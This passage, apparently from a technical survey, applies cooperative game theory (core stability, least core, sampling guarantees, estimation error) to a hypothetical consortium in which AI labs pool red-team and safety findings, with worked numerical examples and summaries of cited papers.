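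### Firms that share customers

*The Stability of Data Exchange in Competitive Markets* (Tang, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed penalty r with a market. Each of n firms uses its own dataset to make predictions for the same customers. The exchange is described by a matrix x, where x(i, j) is the fraction of firm j's data that firm i receives. More data never makes a firm's predictions worse. A firm's payoff is its market share, which rises with its own accuracy and falls with its rivals'.

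An exchange is core-stable if no group of firms can find another exchange, using only its own members' data, that gives every member a larger market share. The firms outside the group respond by sharing all their data with each other, which is the worst they can do to the group in this model. Firms cannot pay each other.

The first result assumes that all customers choose the most accurate firm and that tied firms split the market equally. A core-stable exchange then always exists for any continuous measure of accuracy that never falls with more data. The proof constructs one using groups called candidates, whose members can bring each other to a common accuracy that no outsider exceeds. Only a candidate can block, because a firm below the top accuracy gets no customers. The construction starts with a candidate whose members get the largest market share, or the largest such group if there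 is a tie.

No group can block the result. A blocking group that overlapped with the chosen one would have to give a member of both groups more than the largest share available, which is impossible. If the groups did not overlap, each would be among the other's outsiders, so neither could be more accurate than the other. If they were equally accurate, their union would also be a candidate with at least as large a share per member, and it would have been chosen.

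The stable exchange need not include everyone. If customers judged A, B and C by the number of findings they held, full pooling would give each a third of the market. A and B could leave together and take half each, with 90 findings against C's 40. That arrangement is core-stable because C cannot persuade A to leave it. A would need more than half the market, which would leave C with nothing. The theorem therefore guarantees an exchange that excludes a lab here, which a safety consortium would want to prevent and which might interest antitrust authorities.

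It also depends on the ban on payments. Any two of the three labs can take the whole market, so the three pairs, each given a weight of one half, are worth 1.5 markets in total, and there is only one to divide. If payments were allowed, C could offer A 60 per cent of the market's revenue and keep 40 per cent. A would accept, and B would then have reason to make a better offer to one of them. Market shares always add up to one, so pooling in this model moves customers between firms without creating value for the firms as a whole.

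### Customers who respond gradually

The second result is for customers who favour better firms without all choosing the best. Firm i's market share is

> g(accuracy of i) / sum of g(accuracy of j) over all firms j

where g is an increasing function with g(0) = 0. Economists call demand of this shape logit-style. A firm with second-rate predictions now keeps some customers, so it will accept bargains that would be worthless in a winner-take-all market. In an example from Tang and colleagues, firms 1 and 2 share with each other and exclude firm 3. Firm 3 can then offer firm 1 all its data for a small amount in return. Firm 1 becomes the most accurate and gains customers from firm 2, while firm 3 gains some where it had none.

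The authors measure how far such a market is from stability. In a β-core, no group can multiply every member's market share by more than β, so β = 1 is the ordinary core. If accuracy equals the amount of data received from others, and there are at least three firms, a β-core exists exactly when

> β ≥ the largest value, over group sizes k, of n g(k − 1) / [(n − k) g(n − k − 1) + k g(k − 1)]

with the first term of the denominator equal to zero when k = n. This threshold is always above 1, so the ordinary core is empty. Full exchange achieves the threshold, which makes it as close to stable as any exchange can be.

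For six firms with g(x) = x, the threshold is 9/7. Full exchange gives each firm a sixth of the market. If four firms left and shared data only with each other, each would receive data from three partners, while the remaining two would each receive data from one. Each of the four would then have 3/14 of the market, a gain of about 29 per cent. The formula ignores what a firm learns from its own data. Including that cuts the gain to 20 per cent, which is still a strong reason to leave. As the number of firms grows, the threshold tends to about 1.207 for g(x) = x and 1.333 for g(x) = x². Full exchange gets further from stability as customers respond more sharply to accuracy. In the limit of winner-take-all demand, the exclusive club becomes stable.

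These results assume the outsiders' worst response, so leavers with more hopeful expectations would only make matters worse.

Tang and colleagues prove that equal profit-sharing restores a core. Each group pools its members' revenue and divides it equally. They build the stable arrangement by finding the group with the highest revenue per member, fixing it in place, and repeating with the firms that remain. Any group that might leave contains at least one firm that was fixed earliest among its members. That firm already belongs to the best group available at the time, so it will not leave.

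The repair has two weaknesses for a consortium. First, it requires departing groups to divide their revenue equally too, and nobody could force them to. Second, the stable arrangement may again leave a lab out. If market shares were proportional to findings and A and B pooled without C, A and B would have about 41 per cent each and C 18 per cent, compared with a third each under full pooling. The procedure would therefore group A with B and leave C alone.

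### What the simulations tested

The simulations use a public dataset of 20,640 records on California house prices. Tang and colleagues divided its eight features into three groups and gave each simulated firm some of the records for one group, so a firm needed partners to predict prices well. Finding the core by the method in the proof is computationally hard, so they used a quick procedure that starts with all the firms, repeatedly removes the least accurate, and keeps the smallest group it finds that can beat any opposing group.

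With 12 firms and winner-take-all customers, the procedure found a core-stable exchange in all 30 instances based on the housing data and in 89 per cent of 200 instances with random parameters. It took less than 0.015 seconds with up to 30 firms. The theorem already guarantees that a stable exchange exists, so the success rates measure only how often the algorithm finds one. They do not show whether companies would agree to the exchange, and they do not apply to customers who respond gradually.

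Safety is only partly like predictive accuracy. More records of house prices help every firm that predicts them, and customers can compare the predictions. A red-team finding about one lab's model may not apply to another's, and customers rarely see how many flaws a lab has fixed. Both differences suggest that pooling safety findings would lead fewer customers to switch labs than pooling training data would. The two are more alike when buyers choose a model for its reliability, as a bank or hospital might, or when a finding also reveals how a competitor built its system.

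For safety data, r may also be negative. If a serious accident at one lab brought regulation or public distrust on all of them, each lab would benefit when its rivals fixed their flaws. At r = −0.2, with outsiders staying together, e* falls from −40 with no rivalry to −48, so the pool is more stable. Nobody appears to have measured r for AI developers, and it probably differs between types of finding. A consortium might reasonably start with findings for which shared reputation matters more than competitive advantage.

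### Exchanges with sharing costs

Other theorems leave out rivalry and focus on the cost of sharing. *On the Existence and Complexity of Core-Stable Data Exchanges* (Song, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) defines a participant's payoff as the benefit of the data it receives minus the cost of the data it gives away. Participants do not pay each other. A core-stable exchange always exists if benefits are concave (extra data brings diminishing returns) and costs are convex (each further disclosure costs at least as much as the last).

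The proof again uses balanced collections, in the version Scarf developed for games without payments. Suppose each of the three pairs of labs has its own exchange and a weight of one half. In the three-lab exchange, every lab gives each partner half of what it would have given in that pair. With diminishing returns, half of B's data and half of C's are together worth at least as much to A as the average of its two pair exchanges. With rising costs, sharing half with each partner costs A no more than the average. All three labs can therefore do at least as well together as in any such mixture of smaller groups, which is the condition Scarf's theorem requires.

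Without those two conditions, a stable exchange may not exist. Song and colleagues construct a case with three participants in which data is useless until a participant has nearly all of a partner's dataset, and sharing with two partners causes ruinous losses. If nobody shares, two of them will start. Once a pair is sharing, one member would rather share with the third participant. If the three share in a circle, one of them loses more than it gains and stops.

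A fixed cost of disclosure, like the sharing cost k, is incurred in full at the first disclosure and does not rise after that, so it fails the convexity condition. Legal review or a first public admission of a flaw might work this way, and the theorem cannot be applied to those costs without further argument. Even where the theorem applies, the stable exchange may involve little sharing. If disclosure costs are high enough, an exchange in which nobody shares anything is core-stable.

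Song and colleagues show that finding a stable exchange is PPAD-hard even when one must exist, which means that nobody knows a fast general method for finding it. Without the conditions on benefits and costs, deciding whether a stable exchange exists is NP-hard. Both results concern how the work grows with the number of participants, so they should matter less for six labs than for a consortium that treated hundreds of red teams as players. In Song and colleagues' simulations, the number of steps grew only linearly with the number of participants.

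### Fair returns without money

A stable exchange can still take much more from one lab than it gives back. *The Complexity of Fair and Stable Data Exchange* (Akrami and Chaudhury, 2026) adds a reciprocity requirement that the benefit each participant receives must equal the credit it earns for helping others. One way to assign that credit is to divide each recipient's benefit among its donors using the Shapley value. The model does not include payments, costs of sharing, or rivalry.

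Full sharing among A, B and C fails this test. A learns 40 findings from the others but earns credit for 70 of those they learn. B learns 50 and earns 50, while C learns 60 and earns 30. Without money, the labs can restore the balance by sharing less. If A withholds from C the 30 findings that only A holds, each lab earns credit for as many findings as it receives (40 for A, 50 for B and 30 for C), and no group can improve by leaving. But C is left with 70 findings instead of 100, and its models may keep 30 flaws that a competitor knows about. Under the least core, C would instead pay A 20, and no findings would be withheld. This is a strong argument for using payments in a safety consortium.

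Akrami and Chaudhury build on an earlier proof that reciprocal, core-stable exchanges exist under broad conditions, and study when they can be computed. If datasets overlap, so that each makes the others less useful, a fast algorithm finds an exchange that is exactly core-stable and as close to reciprocal as required. The algorithm starts with full sharing and only reduces it. When one donor gives less, the other donors' credit can only rise, so corrections for one participant do not create shortfalls for others. If datasets are complementary, a donor who gives less also lowers the credit of others, and the problem becomes PPAD-hard. Akrami and Chaudhury developed both results with ChatGPT 6.0 (Astra), then verified and simplified the proofs.

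Different labs' lists of jailbreaks probably overlap. Their incident reports may be complementary, because a pattern might become visible only when several labs compare their cases. A consortium that handled both could compute fair terms more easily for the jailbreaks than for the incident reports.

### Members who choose how much to reveal

Labs may also join a pool but add noise to the data they share. *Data Sharing with Endogenous Choices over Differential Privacy Levels* (Bassily, Donahue and colleagues, 2026) models participants who each contribute one number to a shared estimate of an average and choose how much random noise to add first. More noise protects the contributor's privacy but makes the estimate worse for everyone. The model has no payments, and an arrangement is stable if no single participant wants to leave or join. This is a weaker test than the core because it ignores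 groups.

A member that reveals more bears all of the resulting privacy loss but receives only part of the benefit, so every member adds too much noise. In one example with three identical members, an estimate based on one member's own data has a variance of 1. Pooling lowers the variance to 0.89 if a central designer sets the noise, but raises it to 1.48 if the members choose their own.

If the privacy cost falls fast enough as the group grows, a large consortium that includes everyone is stable. If the cost stays constant or rises, such a consortium is never stable once there are enough members. A small one can still be stable if privacy costs are low, so the result does not rule out a consortium of six. The proposed remedy is for a central body to set one privacy level for all participants, who remain free to stay out. This brings total costs and accuracy to within a constant factor of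 the best possible.

Labs face a similar incentive when redacting an incident report as when adding noise to a number, although the two differ because nobody averages the reports. A lab that deletes details protects itself but leaves the others with less to learn from. A common redaction standard would be more useful than letting each lab decide what to redact.

### Which of these models allow payments

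The least core requires that members can transfer value to each other. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos assume they can, and the three-lab example with the 4/7 limit depends on the same assumption. Tang and colleagues allow revenue transfers only in the version with equal profit-sharing, and only within a group. The other data-exchange models here have no payments. Their theorems about the core concern groups in which every member must gain directly from the data, so they do not establish that a least-core payment scheme would be stable. Exchanges that are stable in these models may also become unstable once side payments are possible.

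### Leaving with what one has learned

All the calculations so far compare membership with never having joined. But a lab that leaves later keeps the findings it has read. In the shared-access game, A gains 40 findings from the pool. After the exchange, A knows all 100 even if it leaves, so it loses only future access.

Suppose that after the first exchange, each lab makes a tenth as many new findings per year as its original library held, with the same pattern of overlap. A makes 6, B makes 5 and C makes 4, for a total of 10 distinct findings. Labs that leave and labs that stay all have the original findings, so these cancel out of every comparison and leave the same game at a tenth of the size.

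The limits on rivalry do not change. A and B still gain by excluding C when r exceeds 2/7, because the new findings they would give up and the advantage they would gain have shrunk in the same proportion. But without rivalry, the least that any departing group loses under a least-core division falls from 40 at the start to 4 a year. If membership carries a yearly sharing cost and there are no payments, A leaves once that cost exceeds 4, whereas a one-time cost of up to 40 would not have stopped it from joining.

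A single bad event could also be enough. Suppose the rules oblige A to report an embarrassing incident. If A expects the pool to be useful for five more years, future access is worth about 20 findings to it, ignoring any discount for delay. Also counting the first exchange would raise the figure to 60 and overstate A's reason to stay by a factor of three.

Payments have the same timing problem. C owes A 20 under the least-core division, but it can refuse to pay once it has read A's findings. The consortium would need to collect the money in advance, or hold a deposit that C forfeits if it leaves. It could also release the original libraries in instalments, so that each lab has something to lose until it receives the last one.

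One-for-one swaps, as in Yang and Kandasamy, are another way to limit the damage when a lab quits. Participants keep their copies after each round, but every swap benefits both sides on its own, and a lab that quits has given as many findings as it has received. But a lab with few findings to trade can receive only a few, even if its models have the most flaws.

The problem is smaller for findings that go out of date quickly. If a developer is about to replace a model, a list of that model's jailbreaks is worth little to a lab that takes it and leaves the pool, and most of the pool's value lies in the next list. Testing methods last longer, so a lab that has learned how a competitor finds flaws can keep using the method for years after it stops contributing.

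## What sampling can guarantee when coalitions cannot all be checked

A program for three labs has six inequalities, few enough to check by hand. If 40 contributing teams were the players, there would be about 1.1 trillion, and each additional team would double that number. For games of this size, researchers usually check a random sample of coalitions and prove that most of the rest are satisfied too. That is enough for many uses in machine learning, but a single blocking coalition can break up a consortium.

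### Why the exact problem is hard

An algorithm called the ellipsoid method can solve a linear program with many constraints without listing them all, if it has a fast separation oracle. *Coreness of Cooperative Games with Truncated Submodular Profit Functions* (2018) explains that this is a procedure that takes a proposed solution and either confirms that it satisfies every constraint or returns a constraint that the solution violates. For the least core, the procedure has to find a coalition whose excess is above e, if there is one.

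For many games, that search is NP-hard, so every known method can take impractically long as the number of players grows. *Cooperative Games with Bounded Dependency Degree* (2017) proves this for games that can be described briefly because each player's contribution depends on at most seven others. Schulz and Uhan showed in 2010 that computing the least core is strongly NP-hard for certain scheduling games, according to *A Linear Programming Approach to Estimate the Core in Cooperative Games* (2025). In games where players share a cost and each new member adds more to the cost of a larger group, even approximating the least-core value to within a factor better than 17/16 is NP-hard, as *Algorithmic Solutions for Maximizing Shareable Costs* (2023) notes.

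Convex games are an exception. *Faster Algorithms for the Least-Core value and the Nucleolus in Convex Games* (2025) gives a method that finds their least-core value in at most 2n − 2 rounds, or 78 rounds for 40 players. The shared-access game for labs A, B and C is convex, but it can lose convexity when labs duplicate work. If A and B hold the same 50 findings and C holds none, A adds 100 when it joins C alone but only 50 when it joins B and C.

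A proof can sometimes replace the search, as it does for free sharing in the shared-access game. It covers every coalition at once but does not identify the division with the largest margin.

Checking all 1.1 trillion coalitions of 40 teams is sometimes feasible. If a computer could work out each coalition's excess in a microsecond by counting findings, one processor could check a proposed division in 13 days, and 1,000 processors could do so in under 20 minutes. Ten more teams would multiply the work by about 1,000. If each coalition's value instead required a one-minute test, checking 40 teams would take one machine about two million years.

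### What random samples cannot reveal

Unlimited computing power does not help if the sampled values lack the necessary information. *Statistical Cost Sharing* (Balkanski, Syed and Vassilvitskii, 2017) proves this for games in which players divide a bill and a coalition leaves if it would pay less alone.

In their construction, 100,000 players form ten groups of 10,000. Each player adds 1 to the bill, except that one secret group's total cost is capped at 5,500. A random coalition that includes each player with probability one half contains about 5,000 members of every group, and almost never as many as 5,500, so the samples look the same whichever group is capped. The full bill is 95,500, so under any division some group pays at least 9,550. If that group is the capped one, it pays at least about 74 per cent more than it would alone.

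With more and smaller groups, the overcharge approaches a factor of two. Balkanski and colleagues conclude that no algorithm using a reasonable number of uniform samples can guarantee every coalition a smaller overcharge, even though these games always have a nonempty core. The result concerns large games and does not affect six labs, whose coalitions can all be listed.

### The probable least core

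The alternative is to give up on satisfying every coalition. *Learning Cooperative Games* (Balcan, Procaccia and Zick, 2015) does this by applying "probably approximately correct" learning, in which a rule that fits enough random examples will probably fit most new ones. Its algorithm finds the smallest total payment that satisfies all the sampled coalitions. If the core is empty, this total may exceed v(N), and a sponsor would then have to pay the difference.

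Balkanski and colleagues then proved a bound on the number of samples for every game with a nonempty core. Yan and Procaccia removed that condition by measuring each coalition's shortfall against e*. An allocation x is in the probable least core if a coalition S drawn from a chosen distribution satisfies

> x(S) + e* ≥ v(S)

with probability at least 1 − δ. The first theorem from Yan and Procaccia is that solving the linear program over a sample of coalitions gives such an allocation with probability at least 1 − p, if the number of samples is on the order of

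> [n + log(1/p)] / δ²

The proof treats the allocation as a classifier that sorts coalitions into "satisfied" and "not satisfied". Each coalition S is written as a list of n + 2 numbers: a 1 or 0 for each player's membership, then −v(S), then 1. The weights are a second list, made up of the n players' payoffs, then 1, then e. Multiplying the two lists term by term and summing the products gives x(S) − v(S) + e, which is zero or more exactly when the coalition is satisfied.

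The VC dimension of rules of this kind, the largest number of points they can sort in every possible way, is at most n + 2. A standard theorem therefore ensures that, with enough samples, every such rule's failure rate on the sample is within δ of its true failure rate. The program's solution has no failures on the sample, so it fails on at most a fraction δ of all coalitions, weighted by how likely each is to be drawn.

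This argument uses the value of e from the sample, whereas the definition uses e*, which nobody has computed. But leaving out constraints can only lower the minimum, so the sampled value is never above e*, and replacing it with e* can only make the test easier to pass.

The same fact limits what a consortium can learn from the sampled value. If that value is positive and the sampled coalition values are correct, e* is also positive and the core is empty. If the sampled value is zero, the core may still be empty, because a coalition outside the sample could rule out every division.

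The sampled program also needs a lower limit on e. Benmerzoug and Delgado (2023), in *[Re] If you like Shapley, then you’ll love the core*, point out that the sample may not include N, so the program has to require e ≥ 0. Otherwise, if only A were sampled and shares could be negative, the program could lower e without limit by paying A more and more at B's expense. Nagarajan and colleagues include each player in a sampled coalition with probability one half, add N and the empty coalition, and also require e ≥ 0. A consortium that wanted to measure its margin could instead add, for each sampled coalition, the coalition of all players outside it, which limits how low e can go but still allows it to be negative.

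### More players and finer solutions

Yan and Procaccia's second theorem replaces n with its logarithm. In return, each coalition may fall short by a further tolerance t, with values scaled so that none exceeds 1. The number of samples is on the order of

> q² [log n + log(1/p)] / (t² δ²)

where q is the largest coalition value divided by the smallest. This helps with datasets that have enormous numbers of points, but not with consortia. Ignoring constants, with t and p both at 0.05, it requires fewer samples than the first theorem only above about 4,600 players, even if all coalitions have the same value. If one lab is worth nothing alone, as in the safety-certificate example, q is infinite and the theorem gives no bound.

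The third theorem shows that the nucleolus, which would break ties, is much harder to approximate. Any deterministic algorithm that reliably approximates the nucleolus excesses of nearly all coalitions needs a number of coalition values that grows in proportion to 2^(n/3).

With 39 players, the proof uses three secret players and divides the other 36 into three blocks of 12. Each pair of secret players has its own block, and together these 14 players can earn 1. Of the about 15 billion coalitions with 14 members, only the three formed this way can earn anything. The nucleolus gives each secret player a third, but random coalitions of 14 almost always have a value of zero and so do not reveal who the secret players are.

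The least core avoids this result only because its definition allows exceptions. An equal split among the 39 players gives each of the three valuable coalitions 14/39 of the total, so each has an excess of 0.64, compared with 1/3 under the true least core. The equal split still counts as a probable least-core allocation because it fails for only three coalitions in 15 billion. The guarantee would be worthless if those three were the alliances that companies were considering.

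### Six labs and 40 teams

Applying the first theorem with δ and p both at 0.05, and ignoring constants, gives the following figures.

| | Six labs | 40 teams |
|---|---|---|
| Proper, nonempty coalitions | 62 | about 1.1 trillion |
| Coalitions with three members or fewer | 41 | 10,700 |
| Samples required | about 3,600 | about 17,200 |
| Coalitions that may fail | 3 | about 55 billion |

For six labs, the theorem requires 58 times as many samples as there are coalitions and still allows the payoff constraint to fail for three coalitions. If e* = 0, those three coalitions block the division, and one blocking coalition is enough to break the pool. Ruling out all failures would require δ below 1/62, which would raise the number of samples to about 34,600.

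These numbers are worst-case bounds, and the method would do better. It takes about 290 random draws, on average, to produce all 62 coalitions at least once, and 3,600 draws would almost certainly do so. The program would then be the exact one. *A Learning Framework for Distribution-Based Game-Theoretic Solution Concepts* (Jha and Zick, 2019) also proves that, for a solution with no failures on the sample, the number of samples needed grows roughly with 1/δ instead of 1/δ². This lowers the 3,600 to about 420. But listing the 62 coalitions is simpler and removes the uncertainty from sampling.

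For 40 teams, the sample is far smaller than the full list of coalitions, but it almost certainly misses the small ones, which are the easiest to organise. A uniformly drawn coalition usually has between 14 and 26 members. Only about one coalition in 100 million has three or fewer, so the chance that 17,200 draws include even one of these is about 1 in 6,000. The allocation could fail for all 10,700 of them and still satisfy the theorem.

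Suppose one large team holds 610 findings and each of the other 39 holds 10, with no overlap. Everyone who joins the pool gets access to all 1,000 findings and bears a sharing cost of 450, so equal shares are worth 550 each. The large team would get 610 alone, and no other team or group would gain by leaving. A uniform sample of coalitions would almost certainly miss the one containing only the large team. Equal shares would then meet every constraint in the sampled program, and the usual tie-breaking rule, which picks the payoffs with the smallest sum of squares, would select them. Equal shares satisfy all but one of the 1.1 trillion coalitions, but the exception is the large team, so the most valuable contributor would leave. The other teams could keep it in the pool by giving up about 1.5 each.

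The theorem assumes that new coalitions are drawn at random, as the sampled ones were. But labs that want to leave choose partners with whom they would gain by leaving, so the coalitions that form are likely to be ones the sample missed.

### Checking the coalitions that might leave

Yan and Procaccia note that the designer can choose the distribution, so a consortium could sample only the coalitions that might plausibly defect. If those are groups of three or fewer among 40 teams, the consortium would do better to list them all, because 10,700 inequalities are fewer than the 17,200 samples the theorem requires. Listing groups of up to five gives about 760,000 inequalities, which is still feasible for a large linear program.

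When labs are rivals, the main threat can come from a large majority that shuts out one weak member, and uniform sampling misses these coalitions as often as it misses small groups. Adding every group that leaves out three teams or fewer doubles the list to 21,400 and pairs each small group with the teams outside it, so the program can measure a margin.

Ownership can shorten the list much more. If the 40 teams belong to six labs and only labs can decide to leave, only 62 of the 1.1 trillion coalitions matter. The consortium can list all 62 and add random samples if it also wants the theorem's guarantee. The 62 extra inequalities do not weaken that guarantee, because the true least core satisfies them too.

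A list based on past behaviour is less reliable. Balcan and colleagues give the example of data in which every observed coalition has at most two members. The resulting division is likely to withstand departures by pairs, but there is no such assurance for larger groups. A consortium that studied only its members' existing bilateral deals would have this problem.

### Searching for the worst violation

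Another approach, constraint generation, searches for the coalition with the strongest reason to leave. It begins with a short list of coalitions, such as the single teams, and solves the program for that list. It then looks for the coalition with the largest excess under the resulting division. If that excess is above e, it adds the coalition to the list and solves the program again. If an exact search finds no such coalition, the division is in the true least core, because every coalition is satisfied at a value of e that cannot be above e*.

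In the example with 40 teams, the first list would already include the large team on its own, so the program would pay it at least 610. In general, finding the most underpaid coalition is the hard part, because no fast exact search works for every game. *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* (Harris, Prasad and Trockman, 2026) studies this search for platforms that must divide credit among the many creators whose work a language model draws on. Its methods include sampling random coalitions and asking a language model which group looks most underpaid.

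Combining a random search with the ellipsoid method requires about n²/δ samples in total, ignoring logarithmic factors, compared with n/δ² for Yan and Procaccia's method. It needs fewer samples when n is below 1/δ, or fewer than 20 players at δ = 0.05. The result is only a probable least-core allocation. A language model's suggestions come with no guarantee, although any violation it finds is real if the coalition's value is correct.

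If a game's values are only 0 or 1, adding members never turns success into failure, and no share is negative, the program needs only the minimal winning coalitions. These are the winning coalitions that would fail if they lost any member. In the certificate example, they are the three pairs of labs. Harris and colleagues prove that if the starting list lacks k of these coalitions, an exact search for the worst violation finishes after k + 1 calls.

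A consortium could also publish a draft division of the payoff and invite any group of members that expects to do better outside the consortium to object before the contract is signed. The labs know their own alternatives, so they might raise objections that a random sample of coalitions would miss, but they would also have a reason to exaggerate how good those alternatives are.

### The Core Lagrangian

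Even a sampled linear program can become too large to solve quickly. Gemp and colleagues avoid linear programs by starting with a rough division of the payoff and repeatedly correcting it.

Their simplest method takes e as given. It begins with equal shares and goes through the coalitions one at a time. If a coalition receives less than v(S) − e, the method raises its members' shares equally to cover the shortfall. It then adjusts all the shares so that they add up to v(N) again and none is negative.

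In the fixed-credit game for labs A, B and C, with e set to 16 2/3, each lab starts with 33 1/3. Lab A needs at least 43 1/3, so its share rises by 10. This raises the total to 110, and taking 3 1/3 from each lab returns it to 100, leaving shares of 40, 30 and 30. Lab B is then short by 3 1/3, and a similar correction gives 38 8/9, 32 2/9 and 28 8/9. After many rounds, the shares approach the least-core division of 43 1/3, 33 1/3 and 23 1/3.

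A second version corrects the shares for a random batch of coalitions at once. Both versions need a separate search for the smallest workable e. The main algorithm, the Core Lagrangian, finds the shares and e together. It adds a penalty weight, which determines how much shortfalls count against a low e. With v(N) scaled to 1, it starts from equal shares, with e and the penalty weight at their upper limits, and repeats these steps:

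1. Draw a random batch of coalitions and calculate each one's shortfall, max(0, v(S) − e − x(S)).
2. Raise the shares of players in underpaid coalitions, then rescale all the shares so that they add up to 1.
3. Lower e by a small fixed amount, but raise it in proportion to the shortfalls and the penalty weight.
4. Estimate the total loss, which is the sum over all coalitions of the squared shortfall divided by twice the coalition's size. Raise the penalty weight if this total is above a small limit γ², and lower it otherwise.
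5. Treat the result as a trial. Draw a new batch, calculate the corrections at the trial point, and apply them to the values from before the trial.

The final division is a weighted average of the shares from all rounds. No step requires solving a linear program, so computers can process very large batches in parallel.

Gemp and colleagues prove four theorems about these methods. The first is that the simplest version converges to a division in the e-core if one exists. But this version goes through every coalition in turn, and the theorem gives no limit on how long it takes to converge.

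The second theorem guarantees that the division is in the core relaxed by e + γ√(2n) if every coalition's loss is at most γ². With 40 teams and γ = 0.01, a value that Gemp and colleagues use in most of their experiments, the extra term is about 9 per cent of the pool's value. Confirming that every loss is within the limit requires checking every coalition or proving something about the game. A random check of 50,000 coalitions would have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of including any group of three or fewer teams.

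The other two theorems describe how fast the methods converge. For the batch version with a fixed e, the expected shortfalls shrink with the fourth root of the number of rounds, so halving them takes 16 times as many rounds. For the Core Lagrangian, a measure of the distance from the solution shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds. These rates alone are not enough to calculate how many rounds a particular game needs, because the constants depend on the size and variability of the corrections.

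Those corrections can vary enormously because the algorithm estimates sums over all 2ⁿ coalitions from each batch. With 40 teams and batches of 1,000, each sampled coalition represents about 1.1 billion others. An underpaid trio is extremely unlikely to appear in a batch, and until it does, it has no direct effect on the shares. The algorithm also keeps e at zero or above, so it cannot measure a stable pool's margin.

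### Coalitions that never form

All these algorithms assume that someone can supply v(S) for any coalition they select. Obtaining these values is a separate problem from the number of coalitions, and it affects six labs as well as 40 teams. Balcan and colleagues consider missing information a greater obstacle to using cooperative game theory than computing time.

A trusted third party that held all the libraries could count the distinct findings for any group of labs, but not the incidents that the group would have prevented on its own. Six labs that have worked only alone and all together have revealed seven of their 63 nonempty coalition values, and a faster computer would not reveal the other 56.

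Balkanski and colleagues assume that the algorithm receives data only on coalitions that have already formed and cannot query others. Their guarantee applies to future coalitions drawn from the same distribution. If no breakaway group has ever formed, the data contain no examples to generalise from.

Leaving unknown coalitions out of the program treats them as if they could never block. Černý (2022), in *Approximations of solution concepts of cooperative games*, criticises both this and setting unknown values to zero, since neither has any reliable connection to the true values. Incomplete games, which Willson introduced in 1993, instead allow for every set of missing values consistent with the known ones. *Player-centered incomplete cooperative games* (2023) distinguishes unknown coalitions from forbidden ones, which have no value because they cannot form. Two rival labs that have never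 worked together are usually an unknown coalition.

In the shared-access game, A, B and C are worth 60, 50 and 40 alone and 300 together. If the labs know only these values and that separate groups never lose value by merging, they can place the value of A and B as a pair only within a wide range, from 60 + 50 = 110 to 300 − 40 = 260.

| Pair | Lowest possible value | Highest possible value | True value |
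|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 110 | 260 | 180 |
| A and C | 100 | 250 | 160 |
| B and C | 90 | 240 | 140 |

e* is −50 if all three pairs have their lowest possible values, which makes the pool very stable, and 50 if they all have their highest, which leaves the core empty. The true e* is −40, but the known values are not enough to determine even its sign. Jha and Zick make the general point that two games can agree on every observed coalition and still require different solutions.

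Where trials are possible but expensive, the labs have to choose which coalitions to test. *Reducing Optimism Bias in Incomplete Cooperative Games* (2024) uses reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error, to choose the coalition values that would most reduce the uncertainty. In the example, two trials are enough to show that e* cannot be above zero. Once the labs know that A and B are worth 180 and that A and C are worth 160, the value of B and C together cannot change that result.

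Because the joint value of B and C is still uncertain, a division that is safe for every possible value must pay them 240 and leave A with 60, the same as it has alone. A third trial would show that B and C are worth only 140 together, so A's share could rise to as much as 160. Lab A therefore has the strongest reason to pay for that trial, although only B and C can carry it out.

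## How far errors in the estimated values weaken the guarantee

Even a consortium that could test every coalition would only have estimates of each one's value. A division based on those estimates can leave some group better off outside the pool. How large the errors must be for this to happen depends on e*.

### Where the errors come from

Test results vary from run to run. If a jailbreak works half the time and testers try it 20 times, the measured success rate has a standard error of 11 percentage points. Graders disagree about whether an answer is harmful and whether two reports describe the same flaw. Severity scores magnify these disagreements. If a severe flaw counts as five ordinary ones, reclassifying four ordinary flaws as severe raises a library's value by the equivalent of 16 ordinary flaws. Models also change, so a finding may be worth less by the time the consortium pays for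 it.

The shared-access game multiplies counting errors by the number of coalition members. If graders treated 10 of the 20 findings that A and B have in common as different flaws, the two labs would seem to hold 100 distinct findings instead of 90, and their estimated joint value would be 200 instead of 180.

### The basic bound

Let w(S) be the estimated value of coalition S, and let η be the largest gap between w(S) and v(S) for any proper coalition. Suppose for now that the consortium knows v(N) exactly. It solves the linear program with the estimates and obtains a division x and a least-core value e_w. Under x, no coalition can gain more than e* + 2η by leaving.

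To see why, take a division from the true least core. No coalition's true excess under it is above e*, so no estimated excess is above e* + η. Since e_w is the lowest maximum that any division can achieve with the estimated values, it cannot be above e* + η either. For the division x that the consortium adopts, this gives

> v(S) − x(S) ≤ w(S) + η − x(S) ≤ e_w + η ≤ e* + 2η

In the shared-access game, e* is −40, so no group gains by leaving as long as every error is at most 20. In the fixed-credit game, e* is 16 2/3, so at least one group gains by leaving even if the estimates are exact. Errors of 20 could raise the largest gain to as much as 56 2/3.

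The guarantee holds for errors of up to 20 but can fail if they are any larger. Suppose the estimates are 20 too high for C, for A and B together, and for B and C together, and 20 too low for the other three coalitions. One division in the estimated least core gives A, B and C 80, 140 and 80. A and C then receive 160 together, exactly what they could get without B, so a slightly larger error could make them leave. The nucleolus of the estimated game gives 100, 120 and 80, which leaves A and C with 20 more than they could get without B. A good tie-breaking rule can therefore provide some protection against error.

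The consortium does not know e*, but it can calculate e_w. If e_w is −η or lower, its division is safe. If e_w is above η, the true core is empty. Between those limits, the consortium cannot tell from the estimates whether the true core is empty. In the fixed-credit game, for example, if the estimates were all 16 2/3 too low, e_w would be 0 and the pool would wrongly appear stable.

*Payoff distribution in robust coalitional games on time-varying networks* (Raja and Grammatico, 2020) studies the robust core, the set of divisions that are stable for every set of values within known bounds. If errors are at most η and v(N) is known, the robust core is nonempty exactly when e_w ≤ −η.

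### When the value of the whole pool is uncertain

Overestimating v(N) also reduces the margin. Suppose the estimates for the smaller coalitions are correct, but the full pool turns out to be worth 240 (80 per lab) instead of 300. If C still pays A 20, the labs end up with 100, 80 and 60. Every pair then receives exactly what it could get without the third lab, leaving no margin.

In general, if n labs share a shortfall of d equally, a group that leaves out one lab bears (n − 1)/n of it. The largest true excess is then at most

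> e_w + η + d(n − 1)/n

For six labs, five-sixths of any shortfall counts against the margin.

A contract could divide the shortfall differently. *Cooperative games with uncertainty* (Grabisch and Lorenzini, 2026) describes a model by Suijs and colleagues in which each player receives an agreed part of the expected value and a separately agreed share of any deviation from it. If the three labs share the deviation equally, the shortfall can reach 60 before a group gains by leaving. If they share it in proportion to their payoffs, the limit is about 55. If C bears it all, the limit is 40, beyond which C would be better off alone.

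### The largest of many errors

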